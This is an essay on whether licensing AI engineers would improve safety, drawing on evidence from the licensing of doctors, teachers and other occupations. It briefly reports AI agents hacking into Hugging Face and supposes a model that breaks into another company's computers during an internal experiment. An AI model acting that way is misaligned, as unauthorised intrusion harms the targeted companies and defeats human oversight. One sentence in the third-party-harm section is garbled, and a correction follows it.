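# Would licensing AI engineers improve safety? The evidence from other licensed occupations

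## What an occupational licence is and how its effects are measured

An occupational licence is legal permission to do a kind of work, and doing that work without one is an offence. Doctors and lawyers need a licence almost everywhere, and some places also license barbers, taxi drivers and tree surgeons. Some lawyers, engineering societies and professional bodies now propose licensing the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, arguing that their mistakes could hurt the public. Judging whether this would make AI safer depends partly on knowing how AI companies work and partly on knowing what licences have achieved in other occupations. Economists have disputed what licensing achieves for more than sixty years.

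Under occupational licensing, the state keeps out people who fail an exam or lack the required training, limits what licence holders may do, and can suspend or revoke the licence of someone who does bad work (Svorny 1997, *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*). A licensing board usually handles admission and discipline, and most boards consist largely of members of the occupation. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, cites a survey by Walter Gellhorn, who found that practitioners held every seat on three-quarters of American boards.

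Licences also differ in whether they cover a whole occupation or only certain tasks. In Britain, for example, an unlicensed electrician can do many installations, but a licensed one must inspect them and certify that they are safe (Kleiner, 2017, *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*). A law on AI could require a licence for every engineer, or only for the person who signs off a model.

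### Certificates, registers, company licences and product approval

Certification is a credential showing that a person met a standard, but people without it may still do the work. Friedman gave the example of accountancy in the early 1960s, when anybody in most American states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could use the title "certified public accountant". He noted that many states were reserving more and more tasks for certified accountants, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Certifications and licenses*, uses a narrower definition, under which only a non-governmental body can issue a certification.

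Registration is less demanding. People must put their names on an official list before they work, but the authority turns nobody away. Friedman gave the example of taxi drivers. If each driver displays a number in the cab, a passenger who is robbed by the driver only has to remember the number to identify him. Kleiner uses "registration" for a slightly stricter system, in which the government removes people from the list after repeated complaints.

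A company licence permits an organisation to carry on an activity, as a taxicab company's operating permit does. If the company loses its permit, all its drivers stop work, however good they are, but the company can replace a driver who loses a personal licence. Product approval applies to the product itself. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, but the regulator does not license the chemists who developed the medicine. The corresponding choices in AI are to license engineers, license the companies that train large models, or approve each model.

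In medicine, people have begun to speak of licensing the AI itself. Such a licence belongs to the software or the firm that sells it, and so differs from a licence for an engineer. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic, compares two recent schemes. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has drafted a model state bill under which a company could obtain a licence to diagnose and treat patients through software, in some cases with no human supervising each decision. The American Medical Association also writes of licensure for clinical AI, but means authorisation for a system to work in a defined role, "not licensure to practice medicine". A more hostile proposal put to its members in the spring, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent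 licences for AI "providers".

### The economic arguments

One argument for licensing is based on buyers' inability to judge quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem with used cars. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers would value it at one and a half times as much. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot tell how good a car is, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they will not pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and average quality drops to 0.375, which buyers value at about 0.56. However low the price falls, buyers value the average car on offer at only three-quarters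 of the price, so no cars are sold.

Patients also have difficulty telling which surgeons are good. If they cannot tell, they will not pay extra for the good ones, who then have less reason to stay in the profession. Akerlof listed several institutions that help, including guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains, and wrote two sentences on the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Leland took up the idea in 1979 and showed that a minimum standard can leave people better off in some cases, though it is not generally the best possible remedy. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

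Buyers can learn who has met a standard from a certificate as well as from a licence, so their ignorance is a weaker reason to require a licence than it first appears. Friedman made this argument, adding that buyers who know who has met the standard and still prefer someone cheaper have made their own choice. Svorny, reviewing the debate 35 years later, agreed that the "lemons" argument, which rests on buyers' ignorance, does not justify a licence over a certificate.

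The other classic argument is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor sold the service. Friedman's example was an incompetent physician who starts an epidemic. Certification doesn't protect the neighbours, because a patient who knowingly chooses a bad doctor also puts the neighbours' health at risk. Friedman, who opposed licensing even for doctors, accepted that this argument had some appeal, but remarked that advocates of licensing seldom relied on it. Svorny adds that licensing may give practitioners a reason to behave well, because they could lose a licence that took years to earn.

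For AI engineers, third-party harm seems to me-free ground on which a licence could rest.

(Correction: the garbled sentence above should read "For AI engineers, third-party harm is the stronger ground for a licence.")

Employers can test AI engineers at length before hiring them. The employers that matter most here are frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and they are well informed about the work they are hiring for. But the people whom a dangerous model might hurt have no part in the hiring.

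Friedman, however, observed that pressure for a licensing law nearly always comes from practitioners and rarely from customers whom bad practitioners have harmed. Barbers, for example, care much more about the rules of barbering than their customers, who think about it only a few times a year. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, generalised this into the hypothesis that any occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. He also explained that an established group would rather control entry than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. A "grandfather" clause often exempts existing practitioners from the new requirements, so they collect the higher fees without the expense of qualifying.

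Stigler's own evidence was thin. A later critic in ProMarket called his empirical analysis crude and noted that it consisted of two brief case studies, on trucking and on occupational licensing. His argument also has a logical gap, because a self-interested profession may still lobby for a rule that protects the public. The motives behind a law are a reason to check its effects, but they do not show what those effects are.

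### How common licences are

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6 per cent of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, held a licence in 2025. Another 2.5 per cent held only a certification. The share with a licence was 71.3 per cent among healthcare practitioners and technical staff, 19.1 per cent in architecture and engineering, and 6.4 per cent in computing and mathematics. Computing and mathematics was the only group in which more people held a certification alone (6.9 per cent) than held a licence. Licensing AI engineers would therefore be a significant change for their field, which already makes some use of certification.

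The proportion is similar in Europe. According to the European Commission's report *on the implementation of Directive 2005/36/EC* (2026), the member states have over 5,700 regulated professions, and about 22 per cent of employed people work in one. The Commission took that percentage from a 2016 communication. It matches the result that Koumenta and Pagliero (2019), in *Occupational Regulation in the European Union*, drew from a telephone survey of 26,640 people in spring 2015. The share varies from 14 per cent in Denmark to 33 per cent in Germany, according to Pagliero's *Occupational Licensing in the EU*.

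Job titles don't reliably show who needs a licence. Pagliero notes that an engineer may need one when self-employed but not when working for a company, which is why the newer surveys ask people directly.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Simply comparing people who have a licence with people who do not does not show what the licence does, because the two groups differed beforehand. People who complete years of training may be more careful or more able than those who do not, and would have done better work even without a licence. The comparison can also be biased against licences. Governments tend to license dangerous work, so a raw count of accidents could make licences look harmful.

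Estimates of how much a licence raises pay depend partly on how well researchers account for other differences between workers. Koumenta and Pagliero cite an early American estimate of about 11 per cent and a later one of about 7.5 per cent, which used data that followed workers over time and accounted for more of their characteristics. Their own estimate for Europe is 4 per cent, but they warn that even this cannot account for unobserved traits that lead some people into licensed work.

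Changes in the law offer a way round the problem. Suppose that one state begins to license gas fitters and a neighbouring state does not, and that researchers count carbon monoxide poisonings per million homes in both. The numbers here are invented:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| State that began licensing | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Neighbour without a licence | 46 | 40 | −6 |

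Poisonings fell by 12 per million homes in the first state after it introduced the licence. They also fell by 6 next door, where no law changed, perhaps because people bought better boilers. To separate the licence's effect from such changes, economists subtract the change in the place without the new law from the change in the place with it. Here, that gives an estimated effect of 6 fewer poisonings per million homes. This method, called difference-in-differences, also removes the effect of permanent differences between the states, such as the first state's worse starting point.

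The method assumes that poisonings in the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without the law. If legislators acted because of one unusually bad year, poisonings would probably have fallen anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute that fall to the licence. Grandfather clauses, which let existing gas fitters keep working under the old rules, can instead lead researchers to underestimate the licence's effect. The full effect of the new rules may take decades to appear, and a study that stops after three years will miss most of it.

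Researchers can also compare towns on either side of a state line rather than whole states. These towns often have similar incomes, houses and weather but different licensing rules. The main weakness of this method is that workers can move across the line. If gas fitters who fail the exam in one state start working in the other, the licence makes work on the unlicensed side worse, and the gap between the two sides exaggerates the licence's benefit.

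In quasi-random assignment, something close to chance determines which practitioner serves which client. For example, a patient who arrives at an emergency department usually sees whichever doctor is on duty. Over many shifts the doctors treat similar mixes of patients, so researchers can test whether doctors with higher exam scores have fewer patient deaths. A link between scores and deaths suggests that the exam measures something useful. It does not show how the licence requirement affects the public as a whole, because all the doctors studied have passed, and the people the exam kept out have no patients to compare. The overall effect also depends on how many doctors remain.

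Rare harms are hard to study by any of these methods. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 jobs and a licence halves the rate, a researcher would need records of nearly half a million jobs in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Much of the research therefore concerns wages, prices and complaints, which are far easier to measure.

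## The proposals to license AI engineers

The most detailed case for licensing AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that harmful AI results mainly from bad engineering, by people who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She wants the law to treat AI engineers much as it treats doctors. They would need a licence and a recognised education, and they could lose their livelihood for ignoring the profession's standards.

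Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Within months, developers had produced hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how the virus would spread, and some went from design to hospital use in four weeks. One review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames poor data and basic mistakes in training and testing, which she calls technical errors. She also considers the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate hospitals an ethical error. An exam can test whether someone knows how to check a model, but it is a much weaker test of whether they would refuse to sell a bad one. Sharma similarly expects licences, written standards and discipline to work best against technical errors, and relies on a change in the profession's culture to reduce ethical ones.

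### Who would need a licence

Under Sharma's proposal, people would need a licence to build commercial AI products, but not to do laboratory research or contribute to open-source projects. She compares the exempt groups to physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory and are not practising medicine. Sharma says that AI engineering must include training models and probably includes configuring them, but she would leave a federal licensing board to settle the rest of the definition, including whether it covers compiling training data and testing. The board could also create several grades of licence, or later let unlicensed people do some tasks, as medicine has done with nurse practitioners.

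The research exemption is hard to apply to frontier AI developers, because the same company does the research and sells the product. Sharma writes that research labs and "product factories" merged overnight after the success of ChatGPT. A model can also do damage before anyone sells it. If an engineer trains a model for an internal experiment and it breaks into another company's computers, it is unclear whether the engineer needed a licence. The board could close this gap by requiring a licence for all training runs above a certain size, but Sharma criticises existing rules that rely on computing power, because smaller models can be harmful too.

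### Education, exams and standards

Many universities already offer AI degrees with similar courses, but very few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these subjects compulsory. She says much less about the exam. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, left the licensing body to decide whether to require a particular degree, an exam or several years' experience. There is therefore no draft exam whose results researchers could compare with engineers' safety records.

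The board and professional associations would write the technical and ethical standards. Sharma thinks engineers would keep the standards more current than legislators could, and would be more willing to follow rules they had helped write. Her model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which American psychiatrists use to diagnose patients. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism. She calls the existing AI codes "threadbare" in comparison.

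But six years is a long time in AI; ChatGPT is only four years old. If the profession took as long as the psychiatrists did, its standards would have the same fault that Sharma finds in government regulation. She partly answers this in her earlier article, where she says that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. An early rule of this kind, such as a ban on releasing a model without any safety testing, would take less time to write.

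### Malpractice and discipline

A licence would also change how courts judge an engineer's work. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a common practice was careless, but in a malpractice case the court must respect what competent members of the profession customarily do, as established by expert testimony. An engineer could follow a minority view if responsible experts supported it. According to Sharma, courts will not apply this standard to an occupation without a formal licence. She also wants third parties to be able to sue for malpractice, and notes that professionals cannot use a contract to escape that liability. Employers would probably pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for their doctors.

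A customary care standard protects anyone who does what most colleagues do, so it would protect engineers even if every frontier developer skipped the same precaution. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered malpractice liability for software engineers, doubts that the standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has few agreed practices. Sharma replies that this is why the field needs to become a profession. Licensing might well force engineers to agree on standards, but those standards wouldn't necessarily be strict.

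Many victims of harmful AI would struggle to win in court because they would have to show a concrete injury and prove what caused it. Sharma therefore also proposes disciplinary tribunals. Colleagues or members of the public could complain about an engineer, and the board would investigate. Penalties would range from fines and compulsory training to loss of the licence.

Large teams build AI systems, so a tribunal would also have to decide whom to punish. Sharma bases her answer on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that somebody else would check it. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for all its structural elements. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. That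 person would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Sharma also expects a licence to help engineers resist their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if this would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession prohibited the open release of very capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to release one. This protection depends on the profession having already adopted the rule, so an engineer worried about a danger the standards did not mention would be in much the same position as today.

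Sharma repeated the argument in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the technology company Hugging Face. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, asked her what would change if AI development became a profession. She answered that engineers could dissent from an order without resigning. But she said that this was "not a quick fix", and that engineers would need ways to meet and share information across the industry, because that is how professions develop. If she is right, a licensing law passed next year would take effect well before the industry had developed the professional culture that she expects to bring much of the benefit.

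### Wider and narrower proposals

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, would cover more people. In the Law Gazette in late 2023, they proposed regulating anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", by which they mean anyone paid to do so, including the employees of a non-profit company. Their definition would include a salaried researcher at a frontier developer, whom Sharma's exemption might leave out. It might also include a programmer who adapts a small model for a shop's website.

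Turner and Goodman took the approach from British financial regulation. People enter both finance and AI from many backgrounds, so the rules depend on what a person does, not on their job title or degree. British regulators also supervise the firms, and Turner and Goodman want rules for AI companies and the technology as well as for individuals.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body for licensed engineers, says in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the licensing standards for professional engineers. It mentions energy, water, healthcare, transport and infrastructure. This test is easy to apply to software that runs a water treatment plant, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write advertisements and another to control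 pumps, perhaps without its developer knowing. The proposal fits Friedman's observation that demands for licensing usually come from practitioners, since NSPE's members hold the kind of licence that it wants others to obtain.

NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, three computer scientists in Dublin, would license far fewer people. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023), they propose a new profession, the "AI Architect". Certain systems would need sign-off from a member of this profession, but most developers could still work without a licence. The architect would check that the team had examined its data properly, follow the system through development, oversee substantial changes after release, and explain to the people affected how the system reached its decisions.

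Some companies already appoint "ethical leads", but managers can overrule them or abolish their jobs. An architect's duties would come from statute and take precedence over the employer's wishes, as an in-house solicitor's do. Firing an architect for carrying out those duties could count as wrongful dismissal. Each architect would also need insurance to compensate people harmed by professional failures. There is a precedent in Ireland, where NiFhaolain and her co-authors found that 69 of the 229 regulated professions they examined had to carry such insurance, all of them in work affecting health, safety or people's rights.

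This proposal is to start by requiring an architect for government contracts, and to assess the results by comparing projects that had an architect with projects that had caused harm, such as breaches of human rights. Unlike the other proposals, it includes a way of checking whether the licence worked. But the comparison could mislead for the same reason as comparisons between licensed and unlicensed workers. A company that hires an architect early may already be more careful than its competitors.

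### Britain's computing society

BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, has asked for both licensing and registration. Digital Watch's *Trust in the age of AI* describes an early call by BCS chief executive Rashik Parmar, made while Britain's competition authority was reviewing the AI market. BCS wanted licensing similar to that for doctors, and Parmar suggested a register for computer scientists whose AI work involved critical infrastructure or risks to human life. In 2024 BCS asked the next government to make chartered status "a licence to practice" in areas such as AI, with regular renewal. BCS said it could discipline its own members but could not stop them from working, according to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*.

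BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) proposes a more limited scheme, in which everyone in a public sector technology job, including contractors, would have to register and follow a code of conduct. Engineers who work only for private customers would be exempt, so this is closer to a certificate that one large employer requires than to an occupational licence. A frontier developer might need registered staff for a government contract but not to train a new model. BCS's current register lists only members who choose to appear.

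The report on the public sector cites an August 2025 YouGov survey of 2,202 British adults, in which 85 per cent wanted compulsory registration for IT professionals whose systems affect the public, and 82 per cent wanted registered or chartered status for people in high-impact AI roles. The question about registration mentioned doctors and lawyers, which probably encouraged people to agree. The poll measured what people want, not whether a register would prevent harm.

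An earlier survey of the society's members is more useful. BCS's *AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration* reports the answers of 1,304 members, 19 per cent of whom had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. Of those who answered a question about their employer's support, 41 per cent had received none. Of the members who received no support, 13 per cent had left their jobs or had faced disciplinary action or threats of dismissal. One wrote that managers had "threatened my job if I did it again". If only the members who reported a challenge answered the question about support, that 13 per cent is about 13 people. Still, the survey shows that some engineers notice problems and suffer for raising them. Partly for this reason, BCS also wants protected routes for whistleblowers. It also wants chief executives to share accountability, which licensing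 engineers alone would not ensure.

### Proposals and bills of 2026

AI agents that write code have led to a new argument for licensing. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, fears that companies will stop hiring the junior engineers who used to learn by fixing small bugs. Architects learn their profession without laying bricks. They study, work under licensed architects and pass a six-part exam, and usually need more than a decade from starting college to get a licence. Bellack thinks engineers who direct coding agents could train in a similar way. He adds that a beginner in charge of many agents could do far more damage than one who writes a few bug fixes by hand. He is writing about software engineers in general, most of whom will never work on a frontier model.

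Two state bills in 2026 would have licensed companies rather than their engineers. According to Nonalgorithmic, legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the Cicero Institute's model law on clinical AI, and neither bill passed. The model law's September 2026 draft gives a state 90 days to decide on an application. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

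### Objections and replies

Mittelstadt (2019), an early supporter of licensing, found it odd in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the law licenses many professions but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. He suggested starting with the developers of high-risk or public sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he also explained why the comparison with medicine is weak. A doctor's first duty is to the patient, whereas AI developers have no equivalent of a patient and face pressure to put the company's interests first. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what good practice means. When an AI system goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace the fault to one person, because nobody on a large team fully understands the system.

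Mittelstadt concluded that AI ethics must deal with companies and their business models as well as individual engineers. A licence would supply one thing he found missing, a punishment that affects a person's ability to work, but it would not align companies' interests with the public's. Sharma's rule about final approval would settle whom to blame, but the person who approves a model may still be unable to tell that it is dangerous.

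Another version of this objection is that directors and executives make the important decisions. Sharma replies in her earlier article that they lack the expertise to know what is feasible or wise. A hospital's board sets the budget, but it cannot cut so much that doctors would have to commit malpractice. She also answers the complaint that building AI is an art without firm standards, saying that doctors too prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. Her reply is fair as far as minimum standards are concerned, but doctors can learn whether a drug works from trials, which nobody can run for catastrophes.

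In *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier on Security, March 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to a draft of Sharma's article, but wrote that he had "mixed feelings" and doubted that the idea was feasible. His readers raised more specific concerns. One thought that licensing suits slow-moving fields with agreed practices. Another, a signal-processing engineer, asked whether a filter for controlling a motor might count as AI. Others predicted that licensing would create a closed shop, or pointed out that anyone can download a model built abroad.

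Unlicensed developers of frontier models would be easier to find, because few organisations can afford to train such models. Foreign competition is a harder problem. In her 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma said that comparably powerful models were coming out of China, and that she did not expect the United States to slow down unless its competitors agreed to do the same. An American licence, like an American slowdown, would not apply to engineers in China.

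Sharma accepts that doctors have used licensing boards to restrict entry to the profession, and that the boards, short of staff and money, have often failed to discipline bad doctors. Her AI board would therefore have a generous budget and include members of the public and as many non-practising engineers as practising ones. The Federal Trade Commission would act against anticompetitive rules and might also enforce the professional standards. These precautions are sensible, but they rely heavily on government, and Sharma's case for a self-governing profession began with the claim that government is too slow, too short of expertise and too open to industry influence to control AI on its own.

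Her evidence that licensing improves work is mostly historical. American medicine was terrible in the mid-19th century, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and it improved greatly once doctors needed licences. But medical schools also lengthened their courses and began to teach bacteriology, so the history alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from licensing.

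The proposals contain little about costs. Turner and Goodman, in the Law Gazette, assert that the benefits would outweigh any loss of growth. NiFhaolain and colleagues concede that companies may see an architect as an expensive overhead, but reply that drug companies accept regulation as a cost of doing business. Sharma cites an estimate that liability for AI would add €54.8 billion in value to the European Union's economy, but a government could introduce liability without licensing anyone.

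### The argument in five premises

The proposals differ on whom to license, but their arguments have the same structure. A licence could make AI safer by keeping out unsafe engineers, which depends on premises 1 and 2 below, or by changing how licensed engineers behave, which depends on premise 3. In either case, licensing individuals is worthwhile only if premises 4 and 5 are also true.

1. **Exams can identify safer practitioners.** People who pass must do less harm in their work than those who fail would have done. It isn't enough that they know more.
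2. **Stricter entry improves outcomes even after supply falls.** An exam that excludes weak engineers also excludes some good ones and discourages others from applying, and the public must still be better off.
3. **Licence holders will refuse unsafe work, and boards will discipline those who do it.** The threat of losing a licence must outweigh an employer's power to promote, pay and dismiss.
4. **Harm from frontier AI has causes that individual engineers control.** If the main causes are company strategy, competition or gaps in scientific knowledge, even skilled and conscientious engineers may be unable to prevent it.
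5. **The gain exceeds the cost, and cheaper measures would not match it.** The alternatives include voluntary certificates, protection for whistleblowers and rules for companies.

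## Can an exam identify safer practitioners?

Patients of doctors who scored well on their licensing exams are slightly less likely to die in hospital, which is the best evidence that exams can identify safer practitioners. But the American studies cover only doctors who passed, so they don't show what a pass mark achieves. Research on teachers comes closer to showing this, and its results are less encouraging.

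### Doctors' scores and patients' deaths

American doctors need to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked the scores of 1,744 doctors to the records of 150,907 patients in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. The patients went into hospital between 2017 and 2019 with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). Of these patients, 4,021 (2.7 per cent) died in hospital.

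The researchers averaged each doctor's results on the three parts and used a multilevel logistic regression, which estimates the odds of death while allowing for some patients sharing a doctor and some doctors sharing a hospital. The model also adjusted for the patients' ages and illnesses, where the doctors had trained, and how many such patients each doctor and hospital treated. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 per cent lower odds of death (95 per cent confidence interval, 1 to 11 per cent). At the average death rate, that is about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 27.

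Earlier research gave similar results. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied 2,525 foreign-trained doctors and 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure. Scoring one standard deviation higher on one part of the exam, about 20 points, was associated with a 4 per cent lower risk of death. A later analysis of the records that Abulela and colleagues used put the figure at 5.5 per cent, and USMLE (2023) reports that high scorers' patients also had shorter stays. The agreement is reassuring, but all the evidence comes from one state. Abulela and colleagues also did their work within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam.

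High scorers may also have had younger or healthier patients. The 2025 model compared each patient's age and other illnesses with the average for the patient's group, so it may not fully adjust for doctors whose patients are older or sicker overall. The score also clearly misses much of the difference in safety between doctors. Patients treated by graduates of foreign medical schools had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients treated by American graduates with the same score, a gap as large as the one associated with a difference of three standard deviations in exam scores.

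### What the split between doctors and hospitals means

Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5 per cent of the variation in patients' risk of death to doctors and 12 per cent to hospitals. Their model divides the variation in the log odds of death into 0.19 between doctors, 0.48 between hospitals, and 3.29 between patients who share both a doctor and a hospital. The last figure is the same in every model of this type. The percentages are shares of the total, 3.96, so the result does not mean that doctors cause 5 per cent of deaths. The remaining 83 per cent includes differences in how ill patients were, and luck.

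A five per cent share still allows for large differences between doctors. A variance of 0.19 implies a standard deviation of 0.44, so the patients of a doctor one standard deviation worse than average have about 55 per cent higher odds of death. At a hospital one standard deviation worse than average, the odds double. Some of these gaps reflect sicker patients, because the model used to split the variance does not adjust for patients' characteristics. Even so, an exam that could reliably identify the worse doctors would be very valuable. USMLE scores explain only a little of the difference. After they were added to the model, the variance between doctors was still 0.19 to two decimal places.

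The larger share for hospitals suggests that the organisation matters at least as much as the individual. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) provides some direct evidence of this. In 2002 the body that accredits American hospitals introduced standard performance measures. Over roughly the next two years, the proportion of heart attack patients given aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 per cent, and the gains came in the hospitals that had been doing worst. There was no comparison group, and aspirin use had been rising since the 1990s, but the paper found no effect of similar size in any study of doctors' credentials.

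### Exam marks and later sanctions

*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) tested exams against a different outcome, the sanctions that the General Medical Council imposes on doctors who are unfit to practise. These range from a warning to removal from the medical register. The study used doctors' first-attempt marks in five exams for general practice and hospital medicine. Each exam had between 17,000 and 38,000 candidates, of whom 1 to 1.5 per cent had a sanction. On average, the sanctioned doctors had scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than the rest. The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors with marks near the bottom of the range as for those near the top.

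British doctors take these exams after they have started to practise, so the data include people who failed at the first attempt and are more informative about pass marks than the American data. Wakeford and colleagues found no mark below which the risk of a sanction jumped. A given drop in marks raised the odds of a sanction by the same proportion among strong and weak candidates. They conclude that a pass mark is mainly an administrative convenience, but that lowering it would lead to more sanctions.

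Sanctions are so rare that most low scorers never receive one, despite the twelvefold difference. On the knowledge test for general practitioners, the researchers' model implies that about 4 in 100 doctors near the bottom had a sanction, compared with about 4 in 1,000 near the top. Barring doctors at the bottom level would have excluded about 23 without a sanction for every one with a sanction.

Practical exams identified safer practitioners better than written ones did. Candidates for general practice take a multiple-choice test and also see a series of actors playing patients. When both results were considered together, the gap between top and bottom scorers was about ninefold for the practical exam and threefold for the written one. Practical exams are expensive because each candidate needs an examiner's attention. A version for AI engineers might give candidates a model with a hidden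 fault and check whether their tests find it.

Exams in medical knowledge predict sanctions, which is surprising because many sanctions concern conduct rather than skill. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the conscientiousness that makes doctors study also makes them behave well. If so, an exam for AI engineers might support Sharma's proposal by screening out some people who would make unethical decisions, even though it cannot test ethics directly. But the medical register does not give the reasons for each sanction, so the researchers could not check whether marks predicted misconduct in particular. Sanctions are also an imperfect measure of bad practice, since they usually begin with a complaint. Men and foreign-trained doctors receive more sanctions, but sanctioned doctors had lower average marks within every group the researchers compared by sex, ethnicity and place of training.

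### Board certification

American doctors can also obtain board certification in a specialty, which is not a licence. Staudenmann, Waldner and colleagues (2023), in *Medical specialty certification exams studied according to the Ottawa Quality Criteria*, report that 87 per cent of physicians are certified. The evidence on whether certified doctors are safer is mixed, even for a single condition. Buscemi and colleagues describe a study of 40,684 heart attack admissions in which certified doctors' patients had 15 per cent lower mortality. In another study, of 101,251 heart attack patients, certified doctors were more likely to prescribe the recommended drugs, but their patients were just as likely to die. A third study found fewer deaths among certified doctors' heart attack patients, but no difference for patients who had bypass surgery or a cardiac catheter.

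Staudenmann and colleagues are more positive. They cite a review in which most of 29 studies found that certified doctors gave better care, though they are also surprised by the lack of evidence on how well the exams work. In the Pennsylvania data, certification had no statistically significant link with deaths once the model included exam scores and the other characteristics.

One explanation for the mixed results is that certified doctors are better at following recommended practice, which is what exams test, but that following it only sometimes saves lives. Certification is also voluntary, so doctors who choose it may already have been more careful.

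### What a pass mark achieves

Abulela and colleagues left everyone who failed the exam out of their study. They think this makes the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is, because the doctors they studied had a narrower range of ability than the full group of candidates. They may be right, but even a strong link would not show how much the pass mark improves safety. That also depends on how the people who failed would have performed, whether they eventually pass, and who does the work in their place.

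As a rough calculation, suppose that a stricter exam removed the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of doctors, who would score about two standard deviations below average. If the 2025 result reflects a real difference in skill, their patients' odds of death are about 13 per cent higher than average. Total deaths would then fall by about 0.7 per cent if average doctors took over all these patients, but might well rise if nobody did.

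Teaching is a good occupation for studying pass marks, because pupils take tests every year and states have often changed their licensing rules. *Disparate Impacts of Teacher Certification Exams* (Deneault, Riehl and Zou, 2026) examines a change in Texas, where public school teachers must be certified, so certification is effectively a licence. In 2010 the state replaced its exam for teaching up to grade 4 with a harder one that covered material up to grade 6. First-attempt pass rates for elementary candidates fell from 94 to 77 per cent among white candidates, and from 68 to 45 per cent among Black and Hispanic candidates.

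If the harder exam had kept out weak teachers, those who passed it should have been better than those who passed the old, easier one. The researchers measured teachers by value-added, which is how much their pupils' test scores improve compared with what is expected from the pupils' earlier results. The two groups had about the same range of value-added. When schools had to replace experienced teachers who left, hiring under the harder exam made no significant difference to pupils' scores in maths or English.

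Earlier studies had consistently found that teachers with higher exam scores had higher value-added. So scores can help predict teacher quality even if raising the pass mark doesn't measurably improve it. Part of the reason may be that Texas lets candidates retake the exam up to four times, and most of those who fail eventually qualify. Failing narrowly mostly delayed people's careers, costing them an average of about $10,000 in lost earnings. Another reason may be that the exam now required people who wanted to teach eight-year-olds to know the material for eleven-year-olds, which may have little to do with how well they teach. A harder exam on more relevant skills might have had better results.

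An exam can even exclude the wrong people. According to Deneault and colleagues, a 2023 version of Orellana and Winters (2025), *Licensure Tests and Teacher Supply*, found that failing the exam pushed out people who would have been better teachers. They caution that this finding applies only to candidates near the pass mark, and that the delay in starting work may partly explain it.

Older evidence on teacher testing is similar. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2003) compared American states with and without compulsory tests. A test sets a minimum for whatever skill it measures, but the time and money it requires may deter strong candidates who have other options. The tests raised teachers' wages by 3 to 5 per cent with no matching rise in quality, according to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003). However, Angrist and Guryan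 judged quality by teachers' educational background, not by what their pupils learned.

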